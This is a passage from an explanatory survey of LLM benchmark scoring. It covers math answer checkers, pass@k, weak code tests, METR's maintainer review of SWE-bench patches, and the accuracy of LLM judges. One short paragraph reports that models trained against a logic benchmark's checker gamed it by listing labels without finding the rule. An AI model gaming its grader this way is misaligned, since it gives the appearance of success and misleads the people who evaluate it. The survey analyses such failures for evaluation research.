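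In February 2025 Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard's mathematics test, which consists of 1,324 MATH problems at the highest difficulty level. The models gained credit for an average of 61 more problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), probably because answers there are often sets or matrices. In extreme cases a model gained nearly 90 points on one of these subjects.

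The unevenness of the gains affected the ranking more than their average size. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a box, which the old program could not read. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. On the overall leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks, the top four stayed in place, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

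Higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, and Hugging Face did not report how many wrong answers Math-Verify accepts. Other measurements suggest that it accepts very few, so most of the added credit was probably deserved. Ignoring five examples of the required format is arguably a failure, but not a failure at mathematics, which the column was meant to measure. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

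### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers, including Math-Verify. They collected several models' answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics data sets, one of them MATH. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer matched the known one, and its judgments agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000.

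When the checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and only 78% on the hardest of the four data sets. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve, because the answers to those problems are more complicated to write down. A rule-based checker may therefore understate the best model's lead.

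The figure for MATH alone is somewhat better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. It also cites a finding that the extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher number in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 answers that a common checker had rejected and had two language models recheck them. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one. The most frequent cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval versus an inequality.

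The abstract of *TinyV* describes this as 38% of the model's responses, but it is 38% of the rejected ones, which is a large difference. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly, and the checker rejects all of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The checker then rejects 280 answers, of which 80, or 29%, are right. If the model answers 950 correctly, the same checker rejects 145 answers, of which 95, or 66%, are right. So when a model answers nearly every problem correctly, most of its rejected answers can be right.

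*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several checkers before choosing Math-Verify, and notes that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with more than one answer. The Skywork team also put the known answer inside a box before passing it to Math-Verify, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how much depends on such settings. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. A checker that rejects a rewritten answer is certainly wrong, so no human or model has to decide. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle.

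| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Three-stage checker (string, number, algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. With the default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, so the harder part of checking answers caused few of them. The three-stage checker made no wrong decisions on these answers, but it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of them, and an evaluation would normally count those answers as wrong.

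These percentages show that accuracy figures are hard to compare unless they come from the same checker with the same settings. They are not estimates of how many points a model would lose, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin did.

Xin also found that the three-stage checker accepts some wrong answers when the numbers are large. To allow for rounding, the checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the known answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the known answer was smaller. Counting problems often have large whole-number answers, and being off by one is a common mistake in them.

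Some developers have a language model recheck the rejected answers, which recovers many correct ones but reintroduces some of the errors that judges make.

### Pass@k

A model that samples its output at random may pass the hidden tests on one attempt and fail on the next, so accuracy measured from a single attempt per problem is noisy.

Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that passed. To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, imagine drawing k of the n programs at random. There are C(n,k) possible draws, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The draws with no correct program come entirely from the n − c failures, so there are C(n−c,k) of those. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

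1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

For pass@1, k is 1. Of the n possible draws, n − c fail, so the formula becomes 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n, which is the share of attempts that pass.

If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 30%. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain only failures, so the pass@2 estimate is 24/45, or 53%.

A shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 51% here. It allows the same program to be drawn twice, and a second copy of a failed program also fails. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is too low on average whenever k is more than 1, while the formula with combinations gives the right value on average.

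The meaning of the benchmark score changes a lot with k. For three example problems in the Codex paper, the chances that a single program passes are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so the average pass@1 is 36%. With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first two problems and has a 39% chance on the third, so the average pass@100 is about 80%. Someone who receives one program and has no tests to run will see a success rate much closer to 36%.

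### Wrong programs that pass

Tests run a program on a finite number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass if none of those inputs exposes the mistake. Li and colleagues, who built CodeContests, took 50 problems that one of their AlphaCode models had apparently solved and checked one solution to each by hand. They did the same for two older benchmarks and for CodeContests without the extra tests they had generated.

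| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval (Chen and colleagues' 164 problems) | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with generated tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The generated tests removed most of the wrong programs, but 42% of the accepted solutions were correct programs too slow for the competition's limits. Codeforces doesn't display test cases longer than about 400 characters, so the large inputs that expose slow programs were hard to obtain. AlphaCode's published score on CodeContests is therefore higher than it would be in a real competition.

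The 4% figure also comes from only two programs out of 50. The model had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which gave wrong programs many more chances to pass the tests than a single attempt would. The percentages measure how often a "solved" problem had not actually been solved in that setting, not the chance that any given wrong program passes.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did something similar for HumanEval. Their system, EvalPlus, asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs and then altered them automatically to produce many more. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (The counts of the original tests vary a little between papers.)

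In one problem, the program must return the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not keep their order in Python. The original tests happened not to reveal the error, but a new test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists did.

With the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues also report that weak tests had put models in the wrong order. In their main example, two open models built on CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but beat it on the new ones.

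That example depends on how the models produced their answers. Its figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. Liu and colleagues also sampled answers at random, and the table compares pass@1 for both methods.

| Model | Greedy, old tests | Greedy, new tests | Sampled, old tests | Sampled, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
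| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |

With sampling, the order is Phind, ChatGPT, WizardCoder on both sets of tests. For these three models, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling affected the ranking at least as much as the weak tests did. Under greedy decoding, WizardCoder and ChatGPT differ by 1.2 points, or two problems out of 164, which is well within sampling error.

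The problem persists with newer models. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew, even for strong reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Correct programs that fail

Adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but a bad test can reject a correct program. A set of tests that rejects every program has no false positives, but it also rejects all the correct programs.

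This is a serious problem in CodeContests. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether a test input obeys the rules in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed. A failing test might, for example, contain a graph with a cycle when the problem statement rules cycles out. The AlphaCode team's check with 30 correct programs could miss such tests, because the programs can give the same output even on an invalid input.

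Wang and colleagues then ran the tests for 10,166 problems on 1.72 million human submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. One reason was invalid inputs. The other was that some problems have several valid outputs, such as different orderings of tasks that all respect their dependencies, but CodeContests accepts only the stored one.

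Nearly all of these are training problems, and Wang and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the 165 test problems used for the published scores. But the hand check of AlphaCode's solutions was very unlikely to find the fault, because it covered only problems that the model had solved, and the model would rarely solve a problem whose tests reject almost every solution.

CodeContests+ replaces the old tests with validated ones and adds a checker program for problems with more than one correct answer. Almost twice as many problems now have tests that correctly classify at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the incorrect ones. *AetherCode* (2025) describes a more labor-intensive approach, in which experts write tests to catch the wrong solutions the team has collected and a second group of specialists reviews the tests.

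The trade-off remains in recent work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that pass from 8.27% to 2.11%. But for 134 of 257 problems, the new tests also rejected some programs previously judged correct. In some cases the new test had found a real mistake in the program, and in others it was too slow to run.

Reference solutions can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in those for 18 of HumanEval's 164 problems. One of these solutions checks whether a date is valid, and a missing pair of brackets makes it reject 31 December 1999. Sometimes the scoring script contradicts the task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific benchmark that required models to list drugs by their chemical structure codes but searched the output for drug names, so a model could get credit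 only by disobeying the instructions.

Mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, and code tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error depends on what a checker examines and who built it.

### What a correct score leaves out

Even an error-free answer matcher checks only the final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method, and answer matching gives full credit. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a false positive if the score is supposed to measure valid reasoning, but not if it is supposed to measure correct answers.

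In one reported case, a logic benchmark asked models to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but its checker tested only whether the labels were correct. Models trained against this checker learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Detecting this requires a human or automated grader to read the reasoning, as in proof grading.

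For code, the best evidence comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch to fix an issue and succeeds if the patch passes the project's tests.

METR had four active maintainers of three of these projects review 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would accept it and, if not, why.

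Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

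Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a ranking by maintainers' decisions may differ from a ranking by tests even when the tests correctly identify working code.

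The comparison also put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

SWE-bench Verified can also reject valid patches. In METR's small check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found a valid one for 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

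### Prompt format, temperature and contamination

Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Xin cites a 2025 study in which changing the single character that separates the examples in a prompt changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by up to 23% in either direction. Some of this change may come from the scoring. If a new layout leads the model to phrase its answer differently, a crude extraction rule can miss the answer even when the model's choice is the same.

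The chat template can have a similar effect. It is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's in the training data, and it differs between model families. An evaluator who omits the markers or uses another family's gives the model text unlike its training data. The model may then ramble or never state a final answer, and the score will understate its ability.

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. For one of the Codex models, the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many attempts are only useful if they differ. Two pass@1 figures are comparable only if the evaluators chose the temperature in the same way. WizardCoder's drop from 73.2% to 61.6% shows how much the decoding method can change a score.

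Contamination is harder to detect. If a problem and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and it gets the same credit. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand for this reason, after finding more than ten public code repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems. Li and colleagues instead tested AlphaCode on problems that appeared after 21 September 2021, when all of its training data had been public since 14 July or earlier.

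Both precautions worked for the models in those papers, but they lose their effect over time. HumanEval, CodeContests and the competition problems in MATH have been public for years, so a developer who trains on recent web text without filtering out these problems is likely to include some of them. Contamination can change the ranking as well as the scores, because developers differ in how carefully they filter.

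## Whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one

An LLM judge normally has no answer key and cannot run code, so when two models give different answers to a mathematics problem, it has to work out which is right from the problem and the answers alone. Researchers can measure how often it succeeds by testing it on answers that a program or a person has already marked.

### GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions

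In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could tell right answers from wrong ones on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared LLaMA-13B's answer to each question with Vicuna-13B's, once in each order, for a total of 20 trials. A trial counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. The table compares three prompts.

| Prompt | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| General instructions for comparing two answers | 14 |
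| Instructions to solve the problem first, then compare | 6 |
| GPT-4's own solution, written in a separate run, added as a reference answer | 3 |

GPT-4 made such mistakes even on problems that it could solve alone. In the earlier example about the cost of books, it got the three subtotals right but then repeated the wrong total, $295, from one of the answers. With only the question in its prompt, it got the correct total, $280. In a logic puzzle, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, so bananas must cost more than both. Both assistants said that this was false, but GPT-4 called their answers accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation. It solved the puzzle correctly when it wasn't shown the answers.

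A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, which for a judge includes the answers it is grading. If one answer gives a total of $295, the judge is probably more likely to write $295 as its own total. Telling the judge to solve the problem first reduces the failures but leaves the answers in the prompt, which would explain why GPT-4 repeated Assistant B's miscount of 20 integers. The third prompt avoids this because GPT-4 finishes its solution before it reads either answer.

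MT-Bench uses the third method for mathematics. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge also writes its own answer first, but with both models' answers already in the prompt, so its method is closer to the second.

The test is small, and each question appears twice. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be. Zheng and colleagues also counted only the wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, not the right ones it rejected.

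Repeating a comparison in the opposite order does not catch this kind of mistake, because a judge that copies an arithmetic error from one of the answers can copy it both times. In a separate test with pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 86% of the mathematics questions but only 42% of the writing questions.

A reference answer also has to be right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4 reference solutions to MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that trusted this solution would mark a correct answer wrong.

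### How JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *JudgeBench*. They started from questions that a program can mark: college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, mathematics and reasoning problems from LiveBench, and programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the responses. Tan and colleagues kept only the questions that had both right and wrong responses, and took one of each from every question.

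Taking both responses from the same model keeps their style similar, so the judge cannot pick the model that writes better or favour its own responses. It also makes the wrong responses plausible, because they answer questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right.

The program rejected some right answers only because of their formatting, which would have given judges an unintended clue. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini mark the responses too, and removed those on which it disagreed with the program. They ended up with 350 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding.

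The judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different response in each order, or declares a tie twice, the pair counts as an error.

This rule affects what a low score means. Tan and colleagues compare the results with a random baseline of 50%, but a judge that guessed at random for each verdict would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs. A judge that always chose the first response would score zero. The 50% baseline fits only a judge that guesses once per pair and picks the same response both times.

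The table shows the scores of several judges with Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions. The first four models came out in 2024 and the last two in January 2025.

| Judge | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | All 350 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| o1-preview | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
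| o3-mini (high effort) | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's coding score is about chance. GPT-4o's overall score is well above chance, but it still failed on 43% of the pairs. With simpler instructions that asked only for a preference, GPT-4o scored 50.9% overall.

The last three models in the table reason at length before they answer, and they did far better, particularly on code. More reasoning also helped o3-mini, which scored 70.6% overall at low effort and 80.9% at high effort. The coding scores come from only 42 pairs, so o3-mini's true error rate on code could still be several percent despite its perfect score.

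The pairs are harder for GPT-4o than for other judges because they contain its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues measured this effect with 270 pairs of responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly below its score on its own pairs, so Claude's mistakes were probably harder to spot in general.

### JudgeBench scores in 2026

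By September 2026 the best judges were right on more than 90% of the original 350 pairs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.9% for GPT-5.4, 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 87.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, scored 71.7%.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Each judge compared each pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%. The judges returned a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. On the other hand, most of the reasoning models ran at low effort. GPT-6 was the most consistent judge when Li and colleagues reversed the order, so Tan's stricter rule would probably not lower its score much.

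Judges have improved greatly on this test since 2024, but the answers they assess are still GPT-4o's. A 2026 judge that passes can recognise the mistakes of a 2024 model, but ranking current models requires a judge that can recognise the mistakes those models make.

### Judging programs without running them

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. The researchers collected solutions to LiveCodeBench problems from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a program as good if it passed all the unit tests and bad otherwise. They paired one good and one bad program per problem, leaving out problems on which a model's attempts had all passed or all failed.

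The benchmark has 5,352 pairs. The judge chooses between two solutions to a problem in 2,103 pairs, between two attempts to repair a faulty program in 2,409, and between two unit tests in the other 840, where one test gives the wrong expected output. The judge cannot run any code, so it has to decide by reading. It compares each pair in both orders, as in JudgeBench, but Jiang and colleagues average the two results, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

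Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 82.1% over the three tasks. The table gives the results for choosing between two solutions.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 78.1 | 47.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 61.8 | 43.9 | 58.3 |

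Qwen3-8B is a small open model, but it reasons before it answers, and it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13 points. It also beat two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges.

The "hard" scores need careful interpretation because Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many strong judges got them right. The hard pairs are therefore by definition the ones on which judges tend to fail, which is how a judge can score below 50% on them. This sorting does not affect the overall scores.

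Judges were much less accurate on code written by the stronger coding model. Shown only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 90.5% of the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, but on only 72.9% of its own. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 87.4% to 69.0%, so the drop is not just due to Gemini favoring its own mistakes. A stronger model fails on harder problems, and its failures are probably less obvious.

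Jiang and colleagues also required judges to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one in a sample of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 81.9% of cases when Claude had written the programs and 42.5% when Gemini had written them itself. An error rate that looks tolerable for one comparison can therefore become serious when a decision depends on several.

Marking programs one at a time worked worse than comparing them. When ten open models marked each program from 1 to 5, they gave the good and bad programs the same mark in 37% to 60% of the pairs. QwQ-32B, for example, gave the good program the higher mark in 46% of the pairs, the lower mark in 7%, and equal marks in the rest. MT-Bench's judge also marks answers one at a time, but on a ten-point scale.

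Faulty programs sometimes pass unit tests, so both programs in a pair may be wrong. A judge that correctly finds a fault in the one labeled correct can then lose credit.

### Questions that the judge gets wrong itself

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-4 Turbo misjudged answers to difficult problems from the AMC, AIME and SMC mathematics competitions and to zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out the nationality, food and hobby of each person in a line. The researchers considered the error rates far too high for a benchmark, so all of LiveBench's scores come from comparing responses with known answers. The problems were hard for the models of the time; the best mathematics score on LiveBench in late 2024 was 62.9%, achieved by o1-preview.

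Krumdick and colleagues looked more closely at the link between answering a question and grading it. They had six models answer 200 questions, for 1,200 responses in total. Forty of the questions came from MT-Bench, with corrected reference answers. Experts wrote the other 160 questions, on business and finance, along with their solutions. Three analysts with finance degrees then checked each response against the solution and marked it right or wrong. They marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong.

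Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict, then formed 604 pairs of one right and one wrong response. They asked five of the models which response in each pair was more correct. Since these models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

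κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.8 means the judge and the analysts agree 90% of the time, and 0.14 means they agree 57% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Reference answer in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly |
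|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own solution | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Solution written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own solutions helped it judge answers a great deal when the solutions were right, but not at all when they were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern with its own solutions, with values of 0.74 when they were right and 0.19 when they were wrong.

With a correct solution in the prompt, GPT-4o graded responses to the questions it had got wrong almost as well as responses to the other questions. Its difficulty grading them without a solution therefore came mainly from lacking the right answer, rather than from the questions being harder for any grader.

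The average over all questions hides this weakness. With its own solutions as references, GPT-4o had an overall kappa of 0.64, which looks respectable because it had answered most of the questions correctly. The more questions a judge can answer, the less its failures on the rest affect the average, but the rest are often the questions that separate the best models.

The confidence intervals on the questions GPT-4o got wrong are wide, about 0.15 either way, so the fall from 0.28 to 0.14 does not prove that a judge's own wrong solution is worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found stronger evidence when they edited the human solutions to introduce errors. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the analysts was 0.46 with no solution and 0.21 with these false solutions. An unrelated solution, taken from another question, did not cause a similar drop.

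A model can write the reference solutions if people check them. Krumdick and colleagues found a kappa of 0.61 with GPT-4o solutions that people had verified as correct and 0.69 with human solutions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They also claim in their abstract that a weak judge with good references agrees with people better than a strong judge with references from a model. This holds when the judge marks one response at a time. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human solutions, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own solutions. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o was ahead by 0.64 to 0.56.

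### When the weaker model is right

A judge that cannot work out the answer may rely on other signs of quality. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in judgments of mathematics. Eight open models solved problems from MATH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice word problems). Judges then read pairs of solutions and decided whether both, only one or neither was right.

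Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge overall, correctly classified 90% of the answer pairs from GSM8K, 74% from AQUA-RAT and 61% from MATH. The four best judges correctly classified more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were right, but they were least accurate when both were wrong, so part of their success came from a tendency to accept answers.

Stephan and colleagues then looked only at problems that only one of the two models had solved. The judges did well when the stronger model was right, with Llama's accuracy sometimes approaching 100%, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model was right. Across the pairs of models, the judges' accuracy closely followed the difference between the two models' scores.

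Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour the stronger model even when its answer is wrong, perhaps because it writes more convincingly. This is plausible, but if a judge's accuracy is 20%, in the other 80% of cases it could have chosen the stronger model, called both answers right or called both wrong. The problems that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong are also unusual. The weak model may have reached the right answer by luck or by faulty working, and the strong model may have made a mistake that the judge would make as well. Either would lower the judge's accuracy even if the stronger model's style had no effect.

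To see how far surface features could explain the verdicts, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict them without checking the mathematics. Classifiers that used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts, and those that used word frequencies predicted 71% to 76%.

This shows that the verdicts are fairly predictable, but not that the judges ignored the reasoning. Good solutions may differ from bad ones in wording as well as in correctness, so a classifier could to some extent predict even a perfectly competent judge's verdicts. The classifier should be compared with a rule that always predicts the most common verdict, which might do quite well when many pairs contain two right answers.

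The judges were much better at comparing models than at comparing answers. The large judges consistently chose more answers from the more accurate model, and those with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for more than 90% of the pairs of models. A preference for the stronger model helps with this comparison because it adds to that model's total, but it also exaggerates the gap. When used to choose between answers, Llama 3.1 70B improved on the better of the two models by only 0.3 points on average, and a majority vote that included the judge's own answer did at least as well.

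### Whether grading requires solving

Krumdick and colleagues compare a judge that has no reference answer with a student who cannot answer an exam question but has to grade it without an answer key. The usual reply is that checking can be easier than solving. One MT-Bench question asks for a value of x at which 4x³ − 9x − 14 equals zero. Finding one takes some searching, but the answer 2 is easy to check by substitution, since 32 − 18 − 14 = 0.

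Some problems have no shortcut for checking an answer. To decide whether an inequality has 19 or 20 integer solutions, a judge more or less has to count them again. A single input can show that a program is wrong, but the judge has to find that input and trace the program by hand. To confirm that a program is right, the judge needs an argument that covers every input.

Tan and colleagues tested the question directly by having four models solve the JudgeBench problems as well as judge the pairs.

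| Model | Mathematics, solving (%) | Mathematics, judging (%) | Coding, solving (%) | Coding, judging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The published table gives Llama 63.3% for solving mathematics, but no whole number of problems out of 56 produces that figure. It matches 62 of the 98 reasoning problems, so the paper has evidently swapped the two scores.)

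Tan and colleagues conclude that mathematical errors are generally easier to identify and that code is harder to evaluate. The mathematics scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a judge can gain points by guessing and a solver mostly can't. Suppose a judge is right whenever it can solve the problem, and otherwise guesses at random each time it sees the two answers, once in each order. GPT-4o would then score 58.9% plus a quarter of the remaining 41.1%, or 69%. The same calculation gives 71% for Claude, 76% for Llama and 53% for Gemini. GPT-4o and Gemini scored higher than this, but Claude and Llama scored lower, so the results do not show that checking an answer is generally easier than solving the problem.

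In coding, every model scored 14 to 38 points higher at solving problems than at judging solutions, so being able to solve a problem is not enough to judge solutions to it reliably. The likely reason is that a judge that has solved a mathematics problem has a number to compare with the two answers, while its own correct program is little help in deciding whether a quite different program works.

Results from specially trained graders support the same distinction. A reward model is a language model trained to score responses, usually on examples of human preferences. One based on Llama 3.1 8B got 76.8% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge. Some of this gain comes from the scoring rule, because a reward model scores each response separately and so its verdict cannot change with their order. Still, a small model could evidently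 learn to recognise many of GPT-4o's mathematical errors. In coding, however, four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%, the level of guessing.

Li and colleagues (2026) showed which judgments require a judge to work through the problem. They compared GPT-6 with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict in a fraction of a second without writing any reasoning. Both scored 99% to 100% on pairs of programs in which the bug was visible in the text. JEV was 21 points behind on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where the judge has to follow what the program does. It scored 68.4% on logic puzzles, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6.

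A judge can grade a problem well without being able to solve it if its prompt includes a correct solution, and some errors are plain from the text. Otherwise, a model's ability to solve a set of problems is a reasonable guide to how well it will grade them, with code the main exception. This is a problem when the model being evaluated is stronger than the judge. On problems that only the stronger model can solve, the judge may make the same mistake as a weaker model and mark the correct answer wrong.

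## What judges reward besides correctness

A judge that can't identify the correct answer still has to return a verdict, which may then depend on the order of the answers, their length, layout and tone, or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. These features can also affect the verdict when the judge can identify the correct answer, because the instructions in MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto cover much more than accuracy.

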